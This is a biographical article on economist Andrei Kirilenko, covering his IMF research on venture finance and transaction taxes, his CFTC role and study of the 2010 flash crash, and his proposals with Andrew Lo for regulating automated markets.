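# Andrei Kirilenko: career and work on automated financial markets and their regulation

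## From economics training to the IMF and the CFTC, up to 2012

Andrei Kirilenko is a finance economist from Mariupol, Ukraine, who studies financial markets in which computers do much of the trading and has proposed principles for regulating them. He is best known for a study of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US stock and index futures prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Before he became a professor, he spent more than sixteen years in public institutions, first at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in financial trouble, and then at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates futures and other derivatives markets.

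Kirilenko earned his doctorate in economics from the University of Pennsylvania, specialising in finance at its Wharton School. He worked at the IMF for twelve years before moving to the CFTC in May 2008, so he must have joined the Fund around 1996. The CFTC made him chief economist in December 2010. According to his official Cambridge Judge Business School biography, *Andrei Kirilenko*, he became a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management in January 2013, moved to Imperial College Business School in August 2015 and came to Cambridge in July 2019.

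Kirilenko left the chief economist's job in December 2012, though some accounts wrongly give 2014. The CFTC (2012) announced that June that he would leave at the end of the year, and later biographies from The Conversation and from SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, both date his departure to December 2012.

### Who controls a new firm

At the IMF Kirilenko worked on capital markets and financial crises, but one of his best-placed papers from those years has nothing to do with either. Kirilenko (2001), in *Valuation and Control in Venture Finance*, modelled the bargain between an entrepreneur and a venture capitalist, an investor who puts money into young firms in return for a share of them. (A publication list from Cambridge Judge Business School dates the paper to 2002, but its volume of the *Journal of Finance* came out in 2001.)

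The two sides have to agree on a price, meaning how much of the firm the investment buys, and on who makes the decisions. Venture contracts let them settle these separately. An investor might hold a fifth of the shares and still have a veto over major decisions or most of the seats on the board.

Kirilenko assumed that, besides money, founders value control for its own sake, as a private benefit that never appears in the firm's accounts. A founder who fights to stay in charge may therefore know that the firm is worth a great deal, or may simply enjoy running it. An investor cannot easily tell which, and the difference matters for the price because the founder's enjoyment adds nothing to the investor's return.

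In the model, the venture capitalist deals with this by demanding more control than the size of the investment would suggest. That separates what the founder would give up for control from what the founder expects the firm to earn. In exchange, the founder gets better financing terms, more profit from knowing things the investor does not, and a better division of the risk. Both sides can therefore prefer a contract that looks lopsided. The result depends on the assumption about private benefits, because if founders cared only about money, there would be nothing to separate.

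### What a small tax does to a market

Kirilenko's other main paper from the IMF was closer to the subject of his later career, how trades happen. Understanding the paper requires knowing what an intermediary does.

A person who wants to sell a thousand shares immediately will rarely find someone who wants to buy exactly that many at the same moment. An intermediary buys the shares, holds them for a while, and sells them to whoever turns up next. The shares it holds at any given moment are its inventory, which it tries to keep small because the price might fall before it can sell. It makes money from the spread, the difference between the price at which it buys and the slightly higher price at which it sells. Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount at once without moving the price much, and a market has it when many traders stand ready to buy and sell.

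*Securities Transaction Taxes and Financial Markets* (2001), which Kirilenko wrote with his IMF colleague Karl Habermeier, argues against taxing each trade, an idea governments have often considered. Supporters described such taxes as throwing sand in the wheels of speculation. Habermeier and Kirilenko replied that the sand goes "not in the wheels, but into the engine", meaning the process that turns people's wishes to buy and sell into completed trades. They based their case on how much trading matters, what makes prices volatile, how prices form, and what a large volume of trade is worth. They concluded that transaction taxes can reduce liquidity, make prices more volatile and slow the rate at which information gets into prices. They said the same of capital controls, which restrict moving money across borders, when these work like a tax. The paper cites an IMF study of capital controls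 that the two had written with four colleagues in 2000.

The paper began as an IMF working paper in May 2001. The journal version appeared in volume 50 of *IMF Staff Papers* (2003), although the Cambridge list dates it 2001.

Suppose an intermediary buys a share at $99.95 and sells it at $100.05, making ten cents, or about 0.1 percent of the price. Matheson (2011), in *Taxing Financial Transactions*, a survey of the evidence for the IMF, gives 0.1 percent as the average spread on the New York Stock Exchange at the time. A tax of 0.1 percent on every purchase would take the whole ten cents, so the intermediary would have to widen its spread or stop trading.

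Ordinary investors react too. Someone whose portfolio has drifted a little from the ideal mix will leave it alone if correcting it costs more than it gains, and a tax widens the range in which doing nothing is best. It bears hardest on people who trade often, since they pay it again and again. In Matheson's model, a tax at rate *T* on a security that changes hands every *N* years works much like an increase of *T*/*N* in the return that investors demand. Take a tax of 0.1 percent. If investors hold a share for one year on average, the company's cost of raising capital goes up by 0.1 percentage points and the share loses 3.2 percent of its value. If they hold it for ten years, the loss is 0.3 percent. (Both figures assume a discount rate three percentage points above the growth rate of dividends.)

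There is strong evidence that taxing trades reduces trading volume. Sweden introduced a tax on share trades in 1983 and doubled it in 1986. Trading in the eleven busiest stocks in Stockholm then dropped by 60 percent, and a great deal of business in Swedish shares moved to London. When China raised its tax from 0.3 to 0.5 percent in 1997, volume fell by a third.

Lower volume usually means lower liquidity. With fewer traders ready to take the other side, a large order pushes the price further.

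Price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices, then slows down. A trader who works out that a share is 0.05 percent too cheap cannot profit if buying it costs 0.1 percent in tax, so the price stays wrong for longer. Researchers test for this by checking whether today's price change helps predict tomorrow's, which it should barely do if prices reflect news at once. Matheson cites a study of Japan, where price changes became harder to predict from earlier ones after the government cut its tax in 1989, and a study of China, where the tax increase made them easier to predict.

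### The case for the tax

The tax has had distinguished supporters. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes worried that easy trading lets investors guess what others will think of a business next month instead of asking what it will earn. In 1978 James Tobin proposed that many governments jointly levy a one percent tax on currency trades, so that short-term flows of money would interfere less with each country's economic policy. In 1989 Joseph Stiglitz, and Lawrence and Victoria Summers, argued that a tax on securities trades would discourage short-term speculation and so reduce volatility, mispricing, and the talent and money wasted on trading in which one trader's gain is another's loss.

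Burman, Gale and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* that a broad US tax with a base rate of 0.34 percent could raise at most about $75 billion in 2017, or 0.4 percent of national income, and that the burden would fall mostly on the rich.

Habermeier and Kirilenko had a strong case about volume but a weaker one about volatility, where their opponents' case was no stronger. A tax drives away people who trade on rumours and past price movements, which ought to calm the market. But it falls on all traders alike, so it also drives away the informed ones who correct mispricing. Most of the studies in Matheson's survey found that higher trading costs either left short-term volatility unchanged or increased it. A tax of a fraction of one percent also seems unlikely to prevent bubbles, since property markets often have them despite trading costs of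 several percent.

Later evidence from France makes the tax look less harmful than the IMF paper suggested. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes*, found that the French tax reduced trading mainly in the short run. They found only weak signs of a lasting fall in volume or volatility, and no significant effect on how efficiently prices absorbed information. Markets can apparently withstand a carefully designed tax on a narrow set of shares.

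The two camps disagree about whether a market that is already very liquid gains much from becoming more so. Hardly anyone denies that a market in which people can trade is better than one in which they can't, and investors clearly value liquidity, since they accept lower returns on securities that are easy to sell. Neither point settles the disagreement, which came back later over high-frequency traders, who supply a lot of trading volume and whose social value is just as hard to measure.

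Kirilenko also studied bank debit taxes, a cruder relative of the tax, in a chapter written with Victoria Summers. It appeared in *Taxation of Financial Intermediation*, a World Bank volume that also reprinted his paper with Habermeier. Latin American governments that needed money fast had turned to these taxes on bank withdrawals and deposits because they were easy to collect. People responded by paying in cash, passing cheques from hand to hand, and banking abroad. According to Matheson, Kirilenko and Summers found that the taxed transactions shrank by 28 to 47 percent in three Latin American countries, and that the damage to the economy, beyond the revenue collected, equaled 30 to 45 percent of that revenue.

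### The futures regulator

Kirilenko joined the CFTC as a senior financial economist, according to *Kirilenko to step down from CFTC*, a report on the trade news site Risk.net. The agency mainly regulates futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. There are futures on crops, metals, oil and stock indexes. A wheat farmer can use one in June to fix the price of the September harvest, and a pension fund can use one to protect itself against a fall in the stock market. The contracts trade on an exchange all day, and most traders never deliver or receive anything because they make the opposite trade before the date arrives.

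By the time Kirilenko arrived, computers were taking over this trading. In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide on trades and carry them out. Much of it is routine. For example, when a fund wants to sell a million shares, a program splits the order into small pieces to limit the effect on the price. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which programs make many fast trades and hold each position only briefly. Some high-frequency traders act as intermediaries, as people on trading floors used to, but trade in fractions of a second. Matheson gives estimates that algorithms accounted for at least 60 percent of US share trading in 2009, up from about 30 percent in 2006, and for 40 percent of US futures trading.

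When the CFTC (2010) appointed Kirilenko chief economist, it explained that his office advises the commissioners, who vote on the agency's rules, and that its work includes policy analysis, research, expert testimony and training. The agency described his research as being about the role of information in markets and about market microstructure, the detailed mechanics of how trading sets prices.

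Kirilenko's predecessor as chief economist, Jeffrey Harris, had testified that speculators were not behind the surge in oil prices in 2008, and lawmakers were sceptical. Harris returned to academia in February 2010, Rampton reported in *CFTC names flash crash expert as chief economist* (Reuters). After the flash crash in May, Kirilenko served on the joint inquiry by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and commissioners began to seek his advice on what to do about computer-driven trading. He received the Chairman's Award for Excellence, the CFTC's highest honour, that year and was promoted to chief economist on 21 December.

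Kirilenko took over as chief economist while the CFTC was writing many new rules. Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, and Advanced Trading's *CFTC Appoints "Flash Crash" Expert As Chief Economist* noted that the agency was working to bring the swaps market under comprehensive regulation. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. The agency had to consider the costs and benefits of each new rule. A requirement to report every swap, for example, costs dealers money for staff and software but lets regulators see who owes what to whom, a benefit that is much harder to measure than the cost. The CFTC credited Kirilenko with building up its capacity for this kind of analysis, though it did not identify any rule that came out differently because of him.

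He also chaired two subcommittees of the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee, one on automated and high-frequency trading and the other on data standardization. Regulators need standardized data to follow a trader from one market to another, because if two firms record the same customer or contract differently, someone has to match the records before any analysis can start. Kirilenko also represented the agency on two Financial Stability Oversight Council committees, one for systemic risk and one for systemic data. Dodd-Frank created the council to bring US financial regulators together and watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole.

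When the CFTC announced Kirilenko's departure, its chairman, Gary Gensler, praised his "excellent analysis in changing market structures" and his part in the cost-benefit work. Commissioner Scott O'Malia singled out the research on the flash crash and automated trading, and called his work on market microstructure "invaluable" to the advisory committee and the agency. Kirilenko thanked them for the chance "to bring modern financial theory into public policy". He said that at MIT he planned to use what he had learned about markets and regulation to test that theory's main claims.

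## Studies of the 2010 flash crash and high-frequency traders

The flash crash began in the E-mini, an all-electronic futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The E-mini has a higher dollar trading volume than any other product based on US stock indexes, and its price tends to be the first to reflect news about the whole market. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 in May 2010, and the price moves in steps of $12.50, called ticks.

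At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May, with markets already volatile, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the group as Waddell & Reed. According to the joint inquiry on which Kirilenko served, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

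A weakness of that rule is that the program sells faster when volume jumps, which usually happens in a panic, just when buyers are disappearing. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, its target for the next is to sell 4,500, and if 100,000 do, its target is 9,000. This happens even if the extra volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened the market with an auction, as it does each day. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had risen 6.4 percent, nearly back to where it had started.

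Some individual shares fell further than the E-mini, because sellers kept arriving after it had started to recover and found almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

### Sixteen accounts out of fifteen thousand

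Anyone could watch the prices that afternoon, but the public could not see who was trading. The CFTC could. Kirilenko, Albert Kyle of the University of Maryland, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun used the agency's confidential records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. Each record identifies the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second, and which side accepted an order that was already waiting. The joint inquiry drew on their early results in September 2010. The final version appeared seven years later in the *Journal of Finance*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017). (It labels the 2:32 start as Central time, but the rest of the article makes clear that this is Eastern.)

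More than 15,000 accounts traded, and none had an official label such as "market maker", so the four economists sorted them by behaviour. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could not exceed 5 percent of its trading volume, averaged over the three days. Its position during the day, measured every minute, could not typically differ from its end-of-day position by more than 0.5 percent of volume. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day at most 500 contracts long or short, and during the day would usually have to stay within about 50 contracts of its end-of-day position.

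About 200 accounts met the criteria on a typical day. Kirilenko and his co-authors called the 16 most active ones High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They chose 16 because the seventeenth account traded far less. On average, a High Frequency Trader made about 30 times as many trades as a Market Maker. Most of the other accounts were Small Traders, who traded fewer than 10 contracts a day, or Opportunistic Traders, who bought and sold with larger swings in their positions. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15 percent of what they had traded, as a pension fund changing its holdings might.

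The economists classified accounts as intermediaries based on 3 to 5 May and kept those labels for 6 May, regardless of what the accounts did that day. If they had instead picked accounts that held small positions during the crash, their selection would have guaranteed the finding that intermediaries held small positions then.

### What the intermediaries did

High Frequency Traders accounted for 34.22 percent of volume on the three earlier days and 28.57 percent on the day of the crash. They still traded about three quarters more contracts than usual that day, because total volume more than doubled. The Market Makers' share fell from 10.49 to 9.00 percent.

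Neither group took on much risk. The High Frequency Traders' combined inventory never went much above 4,000 contracts in either direction, and the Market Makers' never passed 1,500. Together they held fewer than 6,000 contracts at any time, while the mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 and sold 35,000 before the pause.

This fits an economic theory in which intermediaries keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances, because standing ready to trade costs money all day. When a much larger imbalance of sell orders arrives, the price has to fall until somebody else wants to buy. During the thirteen minutes when prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive. They would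 have bought futures and sold the underlying shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.

Kirilenko and his colleagues also tested whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour. For every second, they compared the change in each group's inventory with the price change in that second and in each of the previous twenty, controlling for the group's existing inventory and its most recent change. They estimated these relationships for normal trading, then checked whether they differed as prices fell and as prices recovered.

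In normal trading, when the price rose by one tick, High Frequency Traders bought about 31 more contracts in that second than if the price had not changed. Market Makers did the opposite and sold about 15. The High Frequency Traders' buying departed from the textbook behavior of an intermediary, which is to sell when others want to buy.

While prices were falling on 6 May, the High Frequency Traders' pattern stayed much the same, but the Market Makers almost stopped responding to price changes in the same second and instead reacted more to changes a second earlier. The economists concluded that the crash had changed how the Market Makers traded but not how the High Frequency Traders did.

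The second half of that conclusion needs some care because it rests on estimates from only thirteen minutes of trading. The estimates rule out a halving of the High Frequency Traders' usual response to price changes in the same second, but they would not reveal a small change. The response did change during the recovery, when these traders sold as prices rose, but a joint test of all the differences gave little evidence that their overall trading pattern had changed.

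Steady behaviour can still be harmful. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further. The market would have absorbed such a sale easily on a normal morning, but by then hardly any buyers were left. The Market Makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

### Trading just ahead of the price

Kirilenko and colleagues' draft of May 2014 gives an example of how High Frequency Traders could behave differently from ordinary intermediaries. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00, and more sellers are clearly on the way. Fast traders sell all 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the selling continues, they buy back the 100 contracts one tick cheaper and make $1,250 between them. A slower trader whose order was waiting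 at 1,000.00 has bought at a price that is already out of date.

The records fit this account. From 3 to 5 May, High Frequency Traders did 34 percent of the buying in which the buyer accepted a waiting offer. Their share was almost 58 percent for the last 100 contracts before the price went up and under 15 percent for the first 100 at the new price. The Market Makers' share barely changed, from about 7 to 9 percent. In the second after High Frequency Traders bought, the price rose by an average of 17 percent of a tick, or about $2 a contract.

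That result is consistent with fast traders picking off outdated orders, but does not prove that they did. The data cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not tell whether the fast traders were reacting to changes in other people's orders or acting on information of their own.

### Did high-frequency traders contribute to the crash?

The drafts made stronger claims about high-frequency traders' role in the crash than the published article did. In May 2011, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues wrote that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. According to the 2014 draft, the traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of everyone else.

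The 2014 draft supported this by arguing that trading just ahead of price changes raises the cost for slower Market Makers of staying in the market. They respond by holding smaller inventories, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large order. Once prices start to fall, the fast traders take all the orders at one price level after another and speed up the fall.

The draft also described contracts passing from one fast trader to the next like a "hot potato". In fourteen seconds just before the pause, High Frequency Traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while their combined position changed by only 200. They absorbed almost no risk, and their heavy trading would have misled any program that took high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers.

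Kirilenko and his co-authors wanted exchanges to make more use of short trading pauses like the one on 6 May. They opposed transaction taxes and limits on fast trading, arguing that the cost would fall on other investors, especially those with the least technology. Kirilenko had made a similar case against transaction taxes at the IMF.

By 2017 the paper's subtitle had changed from "The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market" to "High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market". The main text no longer included the word "contributed", the hot potato passage or the policy advice. The economists said they drew no causal conclusions, because prices and inventories affect each other. A summary for general readers by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *‘Flash Crash’*, kept to the finding that fast traders are not just electronic versions of traditional market makers.

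The evidence supports only the narrower claims. The article still reports the facts behind "contributed", which are the sale of 2,000 contracts and the accompanying price fall. But the claim that fast traders make markets more fragile depends on how much they cost the Market Makers, which nobody in the group measured. According to the 2014 draft, they could not measure it because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data, and other researchers will probably never be able to check the results independently.

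### Rival explanations

Nanex, a market data firm, disputed the starting point of the official account, arguing that the mutual fund group's program never sent orders that could trade immediately, only offers to sell that waited for a buyer. If so, the program is harder to blame for pushing the price down. Kirilenko and his co-authors replied in a footnote, citing a study of the program's trades by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen. It found that half the orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available. This finding undercuts Nanex's claim but doesn't settle how much of the fall the program caused.

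Menkveld and Yueshen offered another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini in line with a fund that tracks the same index, so someone who sells futures is in effect also drawing on buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the seller to depend on traders in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, stock prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the first stocks affected were also the first to crash.

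This seems to conflict with the finding that Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess futures, but both could be true if arbitrage worked for the first several minutes and then failed. The E-mini records cannot show the connections between markets, so if the trouble lay there, an explanation based on those records alone can only be partial.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured how one-sided trading was in the hours before the crash. They take one-sided trading as a sign that intermediaries are dealing with better-informed traders. Such trading is "toxic" to intermediaries, who lose money on it and may withdraw. The measure was abnormally high well before 2:32. This complements Kirilenko's account more than it contradicts it, since it could help explain why buyers were already scarce when the large order arrived.

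A more awkward challenge came in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. Researchers who later examined every order, timed to the millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his orders, even if illegal, had caused the crash.

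The 2017 article does not mention Sarao, and its data could not have exposed him because they omit orders that never traded, which are the ones that matter in spoofing. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the case against him. It does suggest that the market could have crashed without him, since a single sale of 75,000 contracts was already far more than the intermediaries were willing to hold.

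### Who profits from speed

*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, a 2012 draft Kirilenko wrote with Matthew Baron and Jonathan Brogaard, again used E-mini trades with the accounts identified. Before fees, one side's gain in a futures trade is the other's loss, so the economists could calculate who gained from whom. High-frequency firms made steady profits at little risk. The most aggressive firms, which accepted other traders' orders more often than they posted their own and waited, did best, and they gained from both large institutions and small traders.

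Björn Hagströmer joined the project before it appeared in 2019 as *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*. By then it used data from Swedish shares and focused on why some high-frequency firms earn so much more than others. The paper attributes the difference to relative speed, because the first firm to reach an outdated offer gets the whole profit, however fast the others are. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after upgrading their connections to the exchange later earned more.

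If every firm became twice as fast, their ranking would stay the same and their shares of the profits would stay roughly the same, but all of them would have paid for new equipment. That is a better argument against the race for speed than that fast traders make money, since intermediaries have to earn something to stay in business. It doesn't show that the race does more harm than good, because faster firms also manage risk better and can keep prices more closely aligned between markets.

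Kirilenko, Lada Adamic, Celso Brunetti and Jeffrey Harris used trading records to map who traded with whom in the E-mini as a series of networks. They found that changes in the networks' shape helped predict later trading volume and liquidity. In another paper, Kirilenko, Ing-Haw Cheng and Wei Xiong used trading records to study commodity futures. They found that financial investors normally take on risk that farmers and other producers want to shed, but cut their positions when markets are under stress, which returns the risk to the producers.

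### The CFTC stops its research program

Work like this depended on confidential records. In December 2012, six months after the CFTC announced Kirilenko's departure, it received a complaint that economists in the chief economist's office had misused those records. According to the CFTC's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014), managers looked into the complaint for two days, then shut down the research program and banned its economists from publishing or presenting papers. In January 2013 the chairman, Gary Gensler, asked the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to investigate.

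The inspector general concluded that the law allowed the CFTC to use confidential trading data for research, and did not find enough evidence that anyone had misused or unlawfully disclosed it. Witnesses described no instance of misuse, but controls on the data were so weak that nobody could be certain none had occurred. The same weakness may have existed throughout the agency. The office also found what it considered administrative errors in the paperwork for taking on economists. Its published summary names no individual economist.

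The inspector general was harsher about the shutdown. Managers had taken more than eight months to review papers, including some that contained no confidential data even in aggregate, and by October 2013 they had released only three of the 24 pending. The office warned that academics depend on publishing and would stop lending the agency their expertise if they could not publish. Managers strongly disagreed with the office's approach to the facts and the law but promised faster reviews. The office issued its final report on 21 February 2014, the same day the CFTC cleared the new draft of the flash crash study for release.

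In a 2015 report quoted in Zwirb's *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress*, the inspector general said the agency had also cut two thirds of the economists affiliated with the chief economist's office, after what the report called an "unsubstantiated allegation". A January 2016 follow-up, summarized in the CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2016), found some progress, but also found that the chief economist's office was having trouble filling jobs and had restricted research that might prove controversial. The inspector general recommended that the CFTC bring back its visiting scholars, give its economists protected time for research, and stop ruling out topics relevant to its work.

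## MIT Sloan, 2013 to 2015, and proposals for regulating automated markets

Kirilenko joined MIT Sloan in early 2013 as Professor of the Practice of Finance, a title US universities give to people who come to teaching from another career. He had told the CFTC that he planned to test financial theory and "educate a new generation of industry leaders". He also became co-director of the new MIT Center for Finance and Policy with Andrew Lo, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, and Deborah Lucas, who studies the true cost of government lending.

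MIT had raised almost half of the centre's $10 million target and planned seminars in London and Shanghai to help raise the rest, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *MIT Sloan Finance Professors to Fundraise for Center for Finance and Policy*. The founders argued that governments run the world's largest lending and insurance businesses, yet few finance researchers study them. The centre's three lines of research were government financial institutions, the regulation of markets and firms, and systemic risk (MIT Sloan, 2015). Funds Society reported that the centre also planned free online courses for public employees.

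The MIT Center for Finance and Policy held its Inaugural Conference on Finance and Policy in September 2014. The programme included papers on the budget cost of federal mortgage insurance and on why stress tests had given no warning about the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Kirilenko's own paper was about whether regulators listen to the public.

### Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law

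In a lecture at the Isenberg School of Management in Massachusetts, Kirilenko complained that regulators still pictured trading as it was in the 1980s, with people in coloured jackets, when the market had become a system of interacting computer programs. He thought flash crashes probably did little lasting harm to how markets allocate money and risk, but that they mattered because they raised the question of how to organise an automated market.

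Kirilenko and Lo (2013) gave the full argument in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*. Moore's Law is the observation that computing power per dollar grows exponentially, and this growth has made trading much cheaper. Murphy's Law is that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, to which they added "faster and bigger when computers are involved".

They took seriously the savings from algorithmic trading. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began sending out updated quotes automatically. This helped algorithmic traders, who could read the changes faster than people could, but changed little else. A study of the change by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that spreads narrowed and quoted prices became more informative.

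The danger comes from how programs interact. In August 2007 a number of hedge funds that picked shares by computer held similar portfolios. Lo and Amir Khandani think that at least one of them had to sell in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares the other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money, cut their own positions, and caused further losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Cutting positions after a loss is a sensible rule for a single fund, but when many similar funds follow it at once, it creates the losses it is supposed to limit. (The funds would not discuss what had happened, so Lo and Khandani had to infer this from simulated strategies and market data.)

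An exchange's software can also interact badly with traders. When Facebook's shares were due to start trading in May 2012, NASDAQ's computers took up to five milliseconds to calculate the opening price, about 100 times longer than usual. Investors could still change their orders during the calculation, and each change made the software start again, leaving time for more changes. Staff had to break the loop by hand, and trading opened half an hour late. Two months earlier, BATS, the third-largest US stock exchange, had tried to list its own shares on its own system. A bug sent the price from $15.25 to less than a tenth of a cent in a second and a half, and BATS cancelled the offering.

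### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that filled many small investors' orders itself instead of sending them to an exchange. If the lowest price on an exchange was $100.02, Knight could sell to the customer at $100.019 and then try to buy the shares for less elsewhere. Exchanges could not quote fractions of a cent, so they lost this business. On 3 July 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the New York Stock Exchange to compete through a new program starting on 1 August. Knight had four weeks to get ready, and installed its new software the night before the launch.

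When the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system began sending large numbers of mistaken orders, with no cap on their volume. Within half an hour it had caused large price swings in almost 150 stocks. Knight could not cancel most of the trades and had to sell what it had bought, losing $457.6 million. The loss wiped out its capital, and its share price fell 70 percent. Investors put in $400 million to keep it in business, and GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm, agreed to buy it that December.

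The SEC reported in October 2013 that a technician had updated the software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders triggered old code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That code kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they had been filled. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

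Knight fits the argument about interacting programs less well than the hedge fund losses of 2007 do, because it involved one firm's mistake. Kirilenko and Lo linked it to their other examples through competition. Knight was competing with the exchanges for customers, and every check on new software slows a firm down. Firms that skip checks can do better than careful ones until something fails, and then others may share the damage.

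### Five remedies

Kirilenko and Lo considered five popular responses and thought that each had some merit but treated symptoms. They started from a trade-off between the cost to intermediaries of being present in a market all the time and the benefit to other traders of being able to trade immediately. Automation has greatly reduced that cost, while most of the benefit has gone to those who can afford the technology.

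Doing nothing would let trading get cheaper still but would not address the concerns of investors who think the market is unfair. Banning high-frequency trading might make markets more orderly for a while but reduce liquidity, because trading venues have come to depend on high-frequency trading firms. Regulators could instead require these firms to register as market makers, with a duty to keep trading when others want to leave the market. That duty would be appealing after the flash crash, but registration brings capital requirements and legal costs, and some firms would leave the business.

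In arguing against a transaction tax, they repeated much of what Kirilenko had written at the IMF and added a point about hedging. A bank that sells a pension fund protection against a fall in share prices has to keep adjusting its own holdings as prices move, or it bears the whole risk. Since it may have to trade many times to cover one contract, even a small tax on each trade could make the protection too expensive to sell.

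They were least convincing about the proposal to trade at fixed intervals. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made the best-known case for it in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). When the E-mini rises, existing offers to sell a fund that tracks the same index become slightly too cheap, and in a continuous market the first trader to reach them takes the profit. The intermediary who posted an offer tries to cancel it, but many others are racing to accept it, so even a fast intermediary is often too late. Intermediaries cover the resulting losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

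Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. They proposed collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all at one price. A trader who was a millisecond faster would then gain almost nothing, and traders who wanted the outdated offer would have to compete on price.

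Kirilenko and Lo objected that nobody knew how much investors would pay for immediate trading or how they would share the costs and benefits. They also noted that most European exchanges that held periodic auctions in the 1990s had since switched to continuous trading. The first objection is fair, but the second is weak because those auctions made investors wait far longer than a tenth of a second, a delay no pension fund would notice. Kirilenko's later work with Baron, Brogaard and Hagströmer, which traced high-frequency firms' profits to relative speed, also supports Budish's diagnosis. However, frequent auctions would not have stopped Knight's software or prevented the hedge fund losses of 2007.

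### Financial Regulation 2.0

Kirilenko and Lo wanted to redesign the whole regulatory framework because the main US law on stock exchanges dates from 1934. They called their four design principles Financial Regulation 2.0.

*Systems-engineered* means treating a market as one complex system of software, machines and people, as engineers treat a nuclear plant or a railway. Most financial rules end up as computer code, so regulators should write them with that in mind. A firm would have to test whether each of its programs works alone, and how they behave together and in bad conditions. Knight, for example, might have tried its new software on a few orders first and checked that all eight servers were running the same version.

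*Safeguards-heavy* means building automatic limits into several levels of the system, because people cannot react in milliseconds. A firm's software could cap the size of the firm's positions, its broker could apply a second limit, and the exchange could pause trading if both failed. The regulator would have to make sure these limits work together, and people would still oversee them.

*Transparency-rich* means that regulators use their own programs to audit firms continuously. Ideally, firms would give regulators, and perhaps the public, each version of the source code that implements a rule, along with the data used to test it. To show why regulators need computers for surveillance, Kirilenko and Lo described a case of spoofing in which a trader offered 1,000 shares for sale, placed eleven buy orders to push the price up, sold the shares, and cancelled the remaining buy orders, all within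 839 milliseconds.

*Platform-neutral* means that rules should not favour particular operating systems, databases or other technology. A regulator would require a firm to be able to stop its orders quickly but let the firm decide how. Otherwise the rules would lock in old methods and protect established firms from newcomers.

They cited the legal entity identifier as a scheme that already met these principles. It is a machine-readable code unique to each organisation that takes part in financial transactions. It removes the problem of mismatched records, which Kirilenko knew from his CFTC subcommittee on data standardization. A regulator adding up what "Smith Holdings" owes would no longer miss debts that a bank had recorded under "Smith Hldgs Ltd".

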